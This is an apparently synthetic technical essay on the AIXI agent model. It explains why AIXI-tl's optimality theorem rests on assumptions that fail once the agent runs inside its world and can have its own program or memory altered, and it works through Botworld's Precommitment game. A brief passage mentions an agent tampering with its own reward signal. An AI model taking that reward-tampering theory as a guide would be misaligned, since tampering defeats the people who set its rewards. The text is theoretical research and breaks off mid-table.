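# Why AIXI-tl's optimality guarantees fail once the agent can modify its own code

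## AIXI and the assumption that the agent stands outside its world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. Because no computer can run AIXI, Hutter also constructed a computable version, AIXI-tl, and proved an optimality theorem for it. Roughly, AIXI-tl ranks at least as high as every program within given limits of running time and length that can prove its own merit. The theorem treats each program as fixed, but a program on a real computer is stored in memory and can be changed by anything that can write to that memory, including the program itself. This raises the question of whether the theorem's ranking still holds when the agent's own actions can rewrite its program. AIXI is the background to this question because AIXI-tl inherits both its measure of success and its model of an agent from AIXI.

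### The interaction loop

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from rewards. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward (a camera image and the number 1, say). The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, and an environment is a rule that gives percepts, or their probabilities, for every sequence of actions. Both rules may use everything since the first cycle. The only restriction is that a percept cannot depend on later actions.

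The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards rather than just the next reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of a long run of chess games with one move per cycle and a reward of 1 for each win. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would play very badly.

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape for its own calculations. Neither machine can access the other's work tape, and most of the trouble with self-modification comes from this restriction.

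### AIXI's action rule

An agent that knew its environment could find its best policy by working backwards. In the last cycle it should take the action with the highest expected reward. In the cycle before, it should take the action for which the expected reward now, plus the value of the best final action after each possible percept, is highest, and so on back to the present. AIXI does the same calculation without knowing the environment, by averaging over every environment that a computer program could produce. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule for cycle $k$ as

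$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the horizon, the last cycle whose reward counts. The bracket contains the total reward from the current cycle through cycle $m$. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the possible percepts, weighted by their probability. Each max picks the best action for the situation the agent would then be in. The order of the sums and maxes matters because the agent sees the percept of cycle $k$ before it acts in cycle $k+1$. The arg max at the front returns the best current action rather than its value.

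The last sum supplies the probabilities. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for an environment. The condition under the sum keeps only the programs that turn the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into exactly the percepts in question. Each of these has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. This sum is the universal mixture, written ξ. It favors simple worlds but excludes no computable one. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, remark that the shortfall can be read as a chance that the agent dies, though none of their results depends on that reading.

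An example with two cycles and two environments illustrates the rule. The agent can choose A or B, and the percept is just a reward.

| | Weight | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2/3 | 6 | 0 |
| Environment 2 | 1/3 | 6 | 15 |

The program for environment 1 is one bit shorter, so it has twice the weight. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 does not change which action is best. If the agent starts with A, it receives 6 in either environment and learns nothing. B then has an expected reward of 5 in the second cycle, so the agent takes A again, for a total of 12. If the agent starts with B, it receives 0 with probability 2/3, knows that it is in environment 1, and takes A for 6. With probability 1/3 it receives 15, knows that it is in environment 2, and takes B again for another 15. The expected total is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 30 = 14. AIXI therefore starts with B, although A is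 better for a single cycle. The rule needs no separate exploration bonus, because alternating maximum and expectation already accounts for the value of information.

### What holds for AIXI

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by construction, because it selects the actions with the highest expected reward under ξ. Hutter compares this to the standard solution of the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces slot machines with unknown odds. That solution is called optimal because it maximises expected winnings under an assumed distribution of the odds. Hutter also makes the much stronger statement that AIXI is universally optimal, meaning that no program could learn significantly faster. He labels this a claim and an expectation, and does not offer a proof.

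A theorem bounds the error in AIXI's predictions. Suppose μ is the true environment and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Since the mixture ξ includes μ, it gives every sequence of percepts at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that μ gives it. Persistently bad predictions would push ξ below that bound, so the total error is finite. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) shows that the expected sum of squared differences between the predictions of ξ and μ, over all cycles, is at most $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693 plus the constant, even over infinitely many cycles.

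The argument needs the true environment to be in the mixture, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. It allows the world to change over time, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, and the environment may even contain other agents that are learning.

The predictions converge only along the history that the agent produces. Hutter notes that the theorem gives no guarantee for other sequences of actions, so it does not guarantee that AIXI's choices approach those of an agent that knows μ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the matching result for rewards, which is that the agent's estimate of a policy's value converges to the true value while the agent follows that policy.

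The two-environment case shows that an agent can predict its own history correctly and still keep choosing the worse action. If the program for environment 1 is two bits shorter than the program for environment 2, instead of one, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5. Starting with B is then worth 4/5 × 6 + 1/5 × 30 = 10.8, less than the 12 for starting with A. Suppose the agent lives on, always looking two cycles ahead, and environment 2 is the true one. The agent takes A and receives 6. Both environments give that reward for A, so the weights don't change and the agent takes A again, for ever. It continues to value B at 3, when B would give 15.

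Longer horizons make exploration more attractive, but they do not remove the problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) analyzes a case in which each cycle's reward counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. The Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early, because from cycle 100 onward, further exploration is too unlikely to increase its rewards to justify the reward it would give up.

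Neither Bayes-optimality nor convergence guarantees a high reward in a world with irreversible mistakes. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action leads permanently to heaven or hell. The worlds differ only in which action leads where, so no single policy does well in both. A weaker standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires that the agent eventually do as well as is possible from its current situation. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not achieve even this in all computable environments. It is also doubtful that asymptotic optimality is desirable. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet a weak form of it by entering a trap, a part of the world that it can never leave, where the best remaining policy is easy to find and may yield almost no reward. In ergodic environments, roughly speaking, every mistake can be undone. For one class of these, a Bayes-optimal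 agent with a horizon that grows without limit does approach the best possible performance. An agent that can damage its own program is not in an ergodic environment unless something outside it repairs the damage.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal and called this a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, in any class that includes all computable environments. Suppose a second policy did at least as well as the first in every environment and better in one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other.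 This environment is computable even if the first policy is not, because specifying it requires only one finite history and one action. The second policy does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

The same paper shows that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the mixture. The choice of the universal machine $U$ fixes the lengths of programs and therefore their weights. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a mixture that puts nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. An agent that never deviates never gets evidence that deviating is safe. AIXI with such a mixture follows the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and the reward is 1 per correct bit, AIXI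 gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. The construction is artificial, and Leike and Hutter call for a search for more natural universal machines, but they have no criterion for identifying them. They conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

I take that verdict to be about absolute claims of optimality. It leaves Bayes-optimality relative to ξ intact, and AIXI-tl's theorem is also a relative claim. All these limits apply to an agent whose program cannot be modified.

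### Outside the world and inside it

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind and matter. Its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment overwrites its policy. The usual comparison is with someone playing a video game, whom Demski and Garrabrant name Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Above all, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an indivisible atom, because no move in the game modifies the brain that chooses the moves.

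The other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, and because she is smaller than her world, she cannot store an exact model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and she can reason about those parts and change them. Alexei is a dualist agent, and Emmy is an embodied agent, which much of the literature calls an embedded agent. An embodied agent's program, memory and computation are physical parts of the world in which it acts, as is true of any computer that anyone builds.

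AIXI's convergence theorem requires the true environment to be in the agent's mixture, a condition called the grain of truth. Every environment in the mixture can be generated by a program, but AIXI is uncomputable, so a world that contains AIXI is generally not in the mixture and the condition fails. AIXI-tl is computable, which removes this obstacle, but it still computes on a private work tape outside the environment.

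Hutter recognized that an agent's body matters. His 2003 article discusses a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops and receives zero reward from then on. It has no time to learn from the mistake, so its designers must give it some capacity for survival from the start, much as animals have reflexes. Hutter also considers whether AIXI might tamper with its own reward signal, and conjectures that it would probably resist because tampering is unlikely to help its long-term survival. Neither case covers an agent that keeps running with a different program, and AIXI's action rule has no term for that possibility.

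The maxima over the actions after $a_k$ represent the agent's future choices, and the formula assumes that each of these will maximise the same expected sum. This is correct for a dualist agent if the horizon is a fixed final cycle. If the horizon moves forward with time, the agent will later look slightly further ahead than its current plan assumes. In the first version of the example, starting with B is worth 14 only because the agent can respond to the first reward, choosing A after 0 and B after 15. Suppose that taking B also altered the agent so that it chose B again regardless of the first reward. Starting with B would then be worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 30 = 10, less than the 12 for A. A rule that assumes the second choice will be a maximising one still gives B a value of 14 and selects it.

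The persistence premise is the assumption that the same program runs again in every later cycle. It holds by definition for a dualist agent, because the environment cannot access the agent's work tape. For an embodied agent, it is an empirical claim that the agent's own next action can make false.

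## How AIXI-tl works and what its optimality theorem proves

AIXI-tl runs a fixed set of candidate programs in every cycle and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate of its own future reward. Each candidate can be at most $l$ bits long and compute for at most $t$ steps per cycle, and a proof of at most $l_P$ bits must show that it never overestimates that reward.

### Why the machine selects by best vote

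The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to shrink its mixture, keeping only environments whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and run within $t$ steps. Hutter tries this first and works out the cost. If the agent plans $h$ cycles ahead, with $|Y|$ possible actions and $|X|$ possible percepts, each cycle takes on the order of

$$|Y|^h \, |X|^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

steps. With two actions, two percepts and ten cycles, the first two factors already come to about a million. In return, Hutter expects the agent to outperform every agent that assumes one environment from the restricted class and searches all possible futures by brute force. He considers this useless in practice. In chess, it would mean beating any player that searches every continuation within time $t$, and such a player is very poor. Good programs take shortcuts and reuse calculations from earlier moves.

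Hutter therefore applies the limits $l$ and $t$ to the competing agent programs instead of the environments, and he still judges those programs by the full mixture ξ, which includes environments of every length. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) describes AIXI-tl as limiting the description length of the environment, which fits the design that Hutter rejected.

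The ideal would be a machine that runs in time $t$ and does at least as well as every program that runs in time $t$. Hutter suspects that no such machine exists and settles for one that is slower by a constant factor. It runs all the programs within the limits and picks the best output, a method he calls a "best vote". A weighted majority instead combines the outputs of many programs. If a hundred weak chess programs output a pawn move and one strong program outputs a sacrifice, a majority vote chooses the pawn move, while a best vote can choose the sacrifice if the machine has some way of recognizing the strong program.

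### Claimed reward and valid approximation

The ideal measure of a program $p$ in cycle $k$ is the reward to expect under ξ if $p$ chooses all the actions from then on. Hutter writes it as

$$V^{p\xi}_{km} = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

The sum includes every environment program $q$ consistent with the history. The rewards $r_k$ to $r_m$ are those that $q$ returns when $p$ acts from cycle $k$ to the horizon $m$. The examples below divide by the total weight of the remaining environments to keep the numbers readable. Hutter omits this division because it would rescale every program's value equally in any one cycle.

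Hutter allows programs that would have chosen different earlier actions than the machine did, since a program that does badly at the start may be the best later on. Each candidate therefore receives the machine's actual actions as input, along with the percepts.

No program can compute this value exactly, but a program can approximate it from below. It can run more and more environment programs for longer and longer, adding the contribution of each one that reproduces the history. The total rises towards the true value, although the program cannot determine how much is still missing. This works only if rewards are never negative, because a penalty found later would lower the total. Hutter assumes nonnegative rewards for this part of the theory. Katayama notes that AIXI itself does not need this assumption and considers it easy to amend.

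Each candidate must therefore output two things in every cycle, an action $y$ and a number $w$. The number is its claimed reward, an estimate of the reward it will earn from then on. If the machine accepted any claim, a program that printed an enormous number beside a random action would win every vote. Hutter admits only valid approximations, programs that never claim more than their expected reward under ξ. He expresses the condition as a logical predicate:

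$$\mathrm{VA}(p) \;:\Leftrightarrow\; w^p_k \le V^{p\xi}_{k m_k} \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history}$$

Here $m_k$ is the horizon in cycle $k$. The condition only puts an upper bound on the value a program claims, so a program that always claims 0 is valid whatever actions it chooses.

The two-environment example from the account of AIXI shows the effect. With two cycles left, a program that always takes A earns 12 and may claim up to 12. A program that starts with B and then responds to the first reward has an expected total of 14 and may claim up to 14. If both claim their full values, the machine starts with B. But because the vote depends on how much of its value a program can justify, the machine starts with A if the responsive program can justify only 11 of its 14.

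Testing cannot establish VA($p$), because the condition must hold for every cycle and every possible history. After an untested history, a program could win the vote with one false claim. A proof about the program's text can cover all of these cases at once. Such a proof needs a formal language for describing programs and their behavior, and Hutter gives the necessary terms for a related construction in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

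A program can be written so that VA($p$) is easy to prove. In each cycle, the program tries to verify that its claim is low enough, and it outputs a claim of 0 if it cannot. The proof then only has to show that this check works. Hutter also argues that good programs can meet the requirement. He describes a sequence of programs that each add up contributions from environments for a fixed number of steps, then claim the total. Given enough steps, these provable claims come arbitrarily close to the highest value that any policy can have. The number of steps needed may differ between cycles, but the machine can select a different program in each one.

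### The nine steps

The algorithm has a set-up phase, which runs once, and a loop, which runs in every cycle.

1. Write out every binary string of length $l_P$ and check whether it encodes a proof of VA($p$) for some program $p$. Keep the programs for which a proof turns up.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program outputs its claim and action within $t$ steps, change nothing. Otherwise stop it for that cycle and enter a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action. Let $P$ be the resulting set of programs.
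4. Set the cycle counter $k$ to 1.
5. Run every program in $P$ on the history so far, sending the outputs to an auxiliary tape. Each program reads the latest action and percept and continues its computation from the previous cycle.
6. Find the program with the highest claimed reward.
7. Write its action to the real output tape.
8. Read the percept that the environment returns.
9. Add 1 to $k$ and go back to step 5.

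Step 6 compares only the claims, not the actions or the reasoning behind them. All planning and learning take place inside the candidates. A program that loses the vote keeps running and receiving the actual history, so it can win in a later cycle. The machine can also copy a different program in each cycle. If program A wins in cycle 7 and program B in cycle 8, the environment receives one action from A's plan followed by one from B's.

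### The order by claimed reward and Theorem 14

To compare AIXI-tl with other programs, Hutter needs an order that depends on claims, since the true values are uncomputable. His Definition 13 calls a program $p$ "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p'$ if it claims at least as much in every cycle after every history:

$$p \succeq^c p' \;:\Leftrightarrow\; w^p_k \ge w^{p'}_k \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history}$$

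This order is partial. If one program claims 5 after some history and 1 after another, while a second program claims 3 after both, neither ranks above the other. Without the validity condition, a program could rank high just by claiming large values. Among valid approximations, a high rank requires both good actions and the ability to justify them.

By Theorem 14, AIXI-tl is effectively at least as intelligent as any program $p$ that is at most $l$ bits long, computes for at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA($p$) no longer than $l_P$.

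The proof takes a few lines. Let $p$ meet the three conditions. Step 1 finds the proof of VA($p$) and keeps the program. Step 2 does not discard it, because it is short enough, and the timer in step 3 never interrupts it. So $p$ is in $P$. After any history, AIXI-tl's claim is the largest claim made by any member of $P$:

$$w^{\text{AIXI-tl}}_k = \max_{p' \in P} w^{p'}_k \ge w^p_k$$

This holds in every cycle, which is what Definition 13 requires.

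The argument does not depend on the claims being valid, because the maximum of a set is at least as large as each of its members. Validity connects the claims to reward, so the theorem is informative about reward only to the extent that this connection holds.

AIXI-tl's own program is short. Its length is of order $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$, because apart from a fixed piece of code it only has to store three numbers. The running time is another matter:

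| | Order of the cost | When the machine pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ | Once, before the first action |
| Computing | $2^l \cdot t$ | In every cycle |

Suppose a computer performs a billion steps per second and $t$ is a million steps, so one candidate takes up to a millisecond. For $l = 30$, the factor $2^l$ is about 1.07 billion. Ignoring constant factors, one cycle then takes up to about 1.07 million seconds, or 12.4 days. Thirty bits are fewer than four characters of ordinary text, and each additional bit doubles the time.

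Set-up usually takes many more steps, because a proof about a program has to include the program, so it is longer than the program. Hutter expects $l_P$ to be far greater than $l$. Even a 60-bit limit on proof length, far too short for a serious proof, requires $60^2 \cdot 2^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{21}$, steps. The same computer would need roughly 130,000 years before its first action.

Hutter calls the factor $2^l$ unreasonably large and says that the set-up time limits the practical significance of the per-cycle bound. His construction in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm* avoids this factor but requires an even larger fixed amount of computation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber complains in *The New AI* that order-of-magnitude notation hides possibly huge slowdowns.

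AIXI-tl uses up to $2^l$ times as much computing time per cycle as the programs it outranks. The theorem does not compare it with programs that have as much computing time as AIXI-tl, and some of those might do much better. It also excludes programs longer than $l$ bits, so if $l$ is 30, a 31-bit program is outside the comparison.

### Why the highest claim need not bring the highest reward

Theorem 14 ranks claims, so a machine can have the highest claim in every cycle and still receive less reward than a program it outranks. In an example invented for this report, two cycles remain and $P$ contains two programs, A and B. A's first action yields no reward but makes a reward of 10 available in cycle 2, which A's second action collects. B's second action is worth 1.

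| | Claim in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 2 | Reward from copying it in cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Program B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's claim of 10 in cycle 1 is correct, because A would earn 10 if it stayed in control. In cycle 2, A still proposes the right action but claims only 0. VA($p$) allows this because it rules out only claims that are too high. AIXI-tl follows A in cycle 1 and switches to B in cycle 2, so it earns 1 after claiming 10.

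All the candidates' claims are valid here, and Theorem 14 holds in both cycles. But AIXI-tl claimed 10 when its own expected reward was 1, so it is not itself a valid approximation. The proofs in step 1 concern the reward each program would receive if it kept control, which AIXI-tl does not guarantee.

The loss occurs because the programs understate their values by different amounts. If every program claimed its exact value and the horizon were a fixed final cycle, switching could never reduce the expected reward, because each switch would be to a program worth at least as much from that point on as the current one. A larger machine might also contain a third program that proposes A's second action and claims 10 for it, but nothing guarantees that such a program is in $P$ for given limits.

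The timer in step 3 can produce a similar loss. The proof of VA($p$) applies to the program without the timer, which the machine adds afterwards. A program might claim 10 in cycle 1 because of a long calculation it will do in cycle 2. If that calculation takes more than $t$ steps, the timer stops it and substitutes a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action. The claim of 10, though true of the original program, may then be false of the program with the timer. Theorem 14 is unaffected, because it covers only rivals that stay within the time limit, and an extra member of $P$ can only raise the maximum.

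Even an exactly correct claim is about expected reward under ξ, which may differ from expected reward in the true environment. Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and AIXI-tl evaluates its candidates using the same mixture.

### Limitations that Hutter states

Besides computing costs, Hutter lists a limitation involving programs that act well but cannot show it. Such a program may produce good actions quickly but need an unreasonable amount of time to justify them with a high claim. He doubts that a program could act well on sufficiently complex problems without any justification. A strong chess player, for example, usually has some reason for a move. But he concedes that the reason may not translate into an estimate of expected reward under ξ, which is the only thing the vote counts.

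The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game in which this could matter. In each round, the player sees a 512-bit string $h$ and presses 0 or 1, and pressing 1 pays a dollar. Either way, the player then sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose SHA-512 hash is $h$. The hash is easy to compute from $s$ but very hard to reverse. The strings don't affect the payment, so the player should always press 1. The post's author expects AIXI to learn this, because with unlimited computation it can confirm that the new $h$ is a hash like all the previous ones.

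AIXI-tl's candidates cannot find $s$ before they act, so they cannot prove that the simple rule behind the earlier rounds fits the current one. They may therefore have to leave the environment that follows this rule out of their provable lower bounds. In the remaining environments, the current round is a special case, and some of these environments might favor pressing 0. The same problem would return in every round, however many the machine had played.

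A commenter objected that the link between $h$ and $s$ is irrelevant to the link between the button and the dollar, so AIXI-tl should cope. The author replied that AIXI-tl treats a failure to prove that $h$ is a hash as if it were reliable evidence that $h$ is not a hash. The post relies on intuition about which environments have the most weight and does not calculate the weights, so it does not establish that AIXI-tl loses. It does identify a way learning could fail, since a provable lower bound can omit the environments that make an action worthwhile.

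Hutter also notes that VA($p$) may be true of an efficient program but unprovable in the chosen formal system, or provable only by proofs longer than $l_P$. Step 1 then excludes the program, and the theorem does not apply to it. Raising $l_P$ helps only in the second case, and each additional bit roughly doubles the set-up time.

He also notes that candidates must be able to continue strategies that other programs began. A program may steer the world into a situation where it is the specialist, so that no other program can usefully replace it. Hutter compares this to chess, where taking over another player's position in mid-game is usually very difficult but changing players between games can be an advantage. He expects little trouble in worlds that consist of independent episodes. Of the points on his list, this requirement is the closest to the example of A and B. However, he worries that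 the newcomer may be unable to continue the plan, whereas in that example the machine abandons a working plan because of a low claim.

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, stated without qualification that AIXI-tl's behavior converges to AIXI's as its limits grow. The 2003 article makes the more cautious claim that convergence is expected "in some sense". Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit computable, which means that no algorithm can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, in which case increasingly accurate estimates may never settle which one to take.

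If AIXI-tl's actions always converged to AIXI's, running AIXI-tl with larger and larger limits would be an algorithm of this kind. The result therefore rules out the literal reading of Hutter's statement, at least for the version of AIXI that the proof covers. Convergence in value is a more reasonable hope, because an agent whose value is within a small margin of the best possible can still be limit computable.

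### Four premises about the agent and its world

All these limitations apply to a dualist agent, whose program nothing in the world can affect. The theorem also depends on four premises that a dualist agent satisfies automatically. Hutter does not list them. They are an interpretation of his proof, based on asking what must be true for the loop to run as written and for the claims to refer to reward that the machine could earn.

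Steps 5 to 9 contain the persistence premise, that the same program runs again in every later cycle. Step 9 returns to step 5 regardless of which action the machine wrote in step 7. The machine builds the set $P$ once, and the loop never changes it. Definition 13 requires AIXI-tl to have the highest claim in every cycle, which assumes that AIXI-tl is still the program making the claim. If its action in cycle 5 installs a different program, the inequality for cycle 6 still describes AIXI-tl, which is no longer running.

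The definition of value contains the same assumption about each candidate, because it lets $p$ choose every action up to the horizon. Suppose a candidate's next action would replace the whole machine with a program that does nothing. The candidate's claimed value may still include all the reward it would have collected afterwards. VA($p$) does not exclude this claim, because it compares the claim with a value defined as if the candidate stayed in control.

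Step 5 relies on the intact-memory premise, which is that nothing alters the agent's record of the history. The machine adds the latest action and percept to the input tape, and each candidate continues from what it has stored on its own work tape. In Hutter's model, the environment writes each percept once, cannot change it later, and has no access to the work tapes. A program's value depends on the record, because the sum includes only environments consistent with the history. If something changed a recorded reward from 0 to 15, the candidates would discard environments that fit what actually happened and keep others that do not. Theorem 14 covers every history, so its ranking of their claims would still be correct for the altered one, but the claims would describe a situation that the machine is not in.

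Under the free-computation premise, computing between cycles carries no penalty and has no effect on the world. In Hutter's model, the environment waits for the action and then returns a percept, so the expected reward is the same whether the agent took a millisecond or 12 days to choose the action. The theorem gives the machine's computation time per cycle as $2^l \cdot t$, but $V^{p\xi}_{km}$ does not include it. Hutter separates the two on purpose, and he considers the separation of learning speed from computing time one of the key insights behind the theory.

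His example is an encrypted message that the agent can read only by factoring a very large number. No practical set-up time is long enough for this. In theory, AIXI-tl could find the factors during a long enough set-up phase and decrypt easily from then on, and the message would still be there to read. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) recommends taking computing time into account with a different design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is useful.

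The same-environment premise is the assumption that every program compared faces the same environment, which responds to actions and not to code. It follows from the definition of value, in which each environment program $q$ receives only a sequence of actions. Two programs that choose the same actions therefore have the same value, even if their code differs. This allows AIXI-tl to run a candidate on an auxiliary tape, copy its action, and treat the result as if the candidate had acted. But someone who could read the machine's memory would find AIXI-tl's code and many candidates that it might copy next. They might respond to that differently than to the candidate running alone, even if both took the same action.

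## Two games that AIXI-tl loses when it runs inside the world

The simplest way to place AIXI-tl inside a world is to run it on a robot's computer and let it control only the robot's actions. If no action can alter the computer's memory, the same program runs in every cycle and the persistence premise holds. AIXI-tl can still lose to a far simpler program running in the same robot. In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described two games in which this happens. In the Precommitment game, another robot reads AIXI-tl's memory, and in the HeatingUp game, an opponent notices that AIXI-tl's computer is getting hot.

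### The robot and its registers

Soares built the Precommitment game in Botworld, a simulator he wrote with his colleague Benja Fallenstein. MIRI released Botworld as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents. It is a grid of cells that contain robots and items, and it changes in discrete steps according to fixed rules. Every robot has a register machine, a simple computer whose memory is a numbered row of registers. These registers are part of the grid's state, like the robot's position, and other robots can inspect them. *Exploring Botworld*, a guide to version 1.1, explains that the designers wanted simple, concrete versions of situations that existing models of agents handle clumsily, such as one in which others can read an agent's source code.

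Soares imagines a register machine large enough for a big AIXI-tl. Register 0 holds the running program. Register 1 is AIXI-tl's input channel and holds the robot's input, and register 2 is its output channel and holds the command that the robot will carry out. AIXI-tl's code and working memory take up other registers. Its commands can make the robot move or pick things up, but no command rewrites the code.

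### The Precommitment game

The grid has two cells, and the game lasts five steps. The player's robot starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the total value of the items that robots in the left cell hold after step 5, so a robot that never moves scores $1. The player's robot can't take Omega's cargo by force, because it doesn't have time to break through Omega's shields.

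Omega is willing to trade its $100 for the $1 that the player's robot carries. Both robots are to drop their cargo in step 3, which leaves the player's robot just enough time to pick up the $100 and carry it home. Omega has to decide before it can see whether the player's robot drops the $1, so it demands a precommitment, meaning that the memory of the player's robot must already determine what that robot will do next.

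Omega cannot check this by simulating the other robot, because its own program has only four states and AIXI-tl is gigantic. Instead it looks at the robot's first eight registers, numbered 0 to 7, and compares them with a fixed layout. The layout relies on a feature of Botworld, which empties a robot's output register just before the robot's machine runs. A program that has written a command can therefore loop until it finds the output register empty, and this keeps it idle until the next step. Soares calls this a wait loop. Omega requires the following:

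| Register | Required content |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nil, the empty value |
| 4 | The command "Drop 0", which drops the robot's cargo |
| 5 | A wait loop that runs register 6 when it ends |
| 6 | A program that copies register 4 into the output register and then runs register 7 |
| 7 | A wait loop that runs any program the designer likes when it ends |

A robot with these registers is idling in the loop in register 5. In the next step, Botworld empties the output register and the loop ends. Register 6 then commands the robot to drop the cargo, and register 7 keeps the machine idle for the rest of the step. No other code can run between the inspection and the drop, so Omega can be sure of the drop without knowing anything about the rest of the machine. The check wrongly rejects robots that would have kept the bargain in some other way, but Soares designed Omega to tolerate such errors because it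 only cares about not being cheated.

A small hand-written program wins with one move per step:

1. Move right, into Omega's cell.
2. Wait there with the registers in the required layout while Omega inspects them.
3. Drop the $1 cargo. Omega drops the $100 cargo in the same step.
4. Lift the $100 cargo.
5. Move left and finish at home with $100.

The program for steps 4 and 5 is the free code that runs when the loop in register 7 ends. The winning program comes with Botworld, and the supplied game runs it against Omega twice in a row.

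### Why training does not help

A program that has to discover the rules can't be expected to win its first game. Soares therefore has the robot play the five-step game repeatedly, with the contents of its registers carrying over from one game to the next. If the robot is at home when a game ends, AIXI-tl receives a reward equal to the value of the items there. Otherwise the reward is zero.

Suppose AIXI-tl has moved right and Omega inspects it. The registers contain a machine that is about to hold a vote. Omega refuses to trade because this machine could do something other than wait and then drop its cargo. AIXI-tl's earlier commands make no difference, because no command changes the registers that Omega checks. Every possible sequence of commands therefore leaves AIXI-tl with at most $1, so training it to choose a different sequence would not help.

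The same argument applies for any limits $l$, $t$ and $l_P$, and even to AIXI itself in an imagined, uncomputable Botworld with room for it. Nobody has tested the result by running AIXI-tl, which would be far too slow, but the argument depends only on what the robot's commands can change.

Omega allows any program after register 7, so a programmer could put AIXI-tl there and fill the first eight registers by hand. This robot might well win. But in step 3 it would drop its cargo without running a vote, because the hand-written code would have suspended AIXI-tl for that step. The programmer would have made the precommitment, and the robot would be running a fixed routine that calls AIXI-tl between its own moves.

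Some readers objected that AIXI-tl could learn to write the winning program itself if it sat outside Botworld and its output were the initial contents of the robot's registers. Soares agrees, and says his point is that AIXI-tl fails only when it is physically implemented inside the game. The objection shows that Hutter's dualist model is consistent and that AIXI-tl can solve the design problem when someone poses it from outside. But it doesn't help an AIXI-tl that already occupies the registers, and any agent people build will be inside its world.

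AIXI-tl loses even if it learns to predict Omega correctly. After enough games, it can predict that Omega will refuse to trade whatever the robot does. The rule "Omega never trades" is short, so it has a high weight in the universal mixture, and it fits everything that AIXI-tl will ever see. Given that prediction, the best response is to stay at home and keep the $1. Some readers defended AIXI's ability to learn about the machine that houses it, but Soares had not denied that ability, as he told one of them.

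The game contains no trap either. A robot that loses its cargo in one game starts fresh in the next, and AIXI-tl keeps losing only because the better outcome was never available to it.

### Same moves, different environments

Soares targets Hutter's broader description of AIXI-tl as superior to any other algorithm bounded by time $t$ and length $l$. A commenter pointed out that this description overstates AIXI-tl's superiority, because Theorem 14 covers only programs with a proof of validity.

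The correction is right, but it does not protect AIXI-tl here. A programmer can make the hand-written winner always claim a reward of 0, stored in a register beyond the first eight, which makes its validity easy to prove. With large enough limits, the winner meets all the theorem's conditions. AIXI-tl ranks at least as high as this program but earns at most $1, while the program earns $100.

AIXI-tl can even include the winner among its candidates and copy its commands exactly:

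| Program in the robot's registers | Commands | Final value at home |
|---|---|---|
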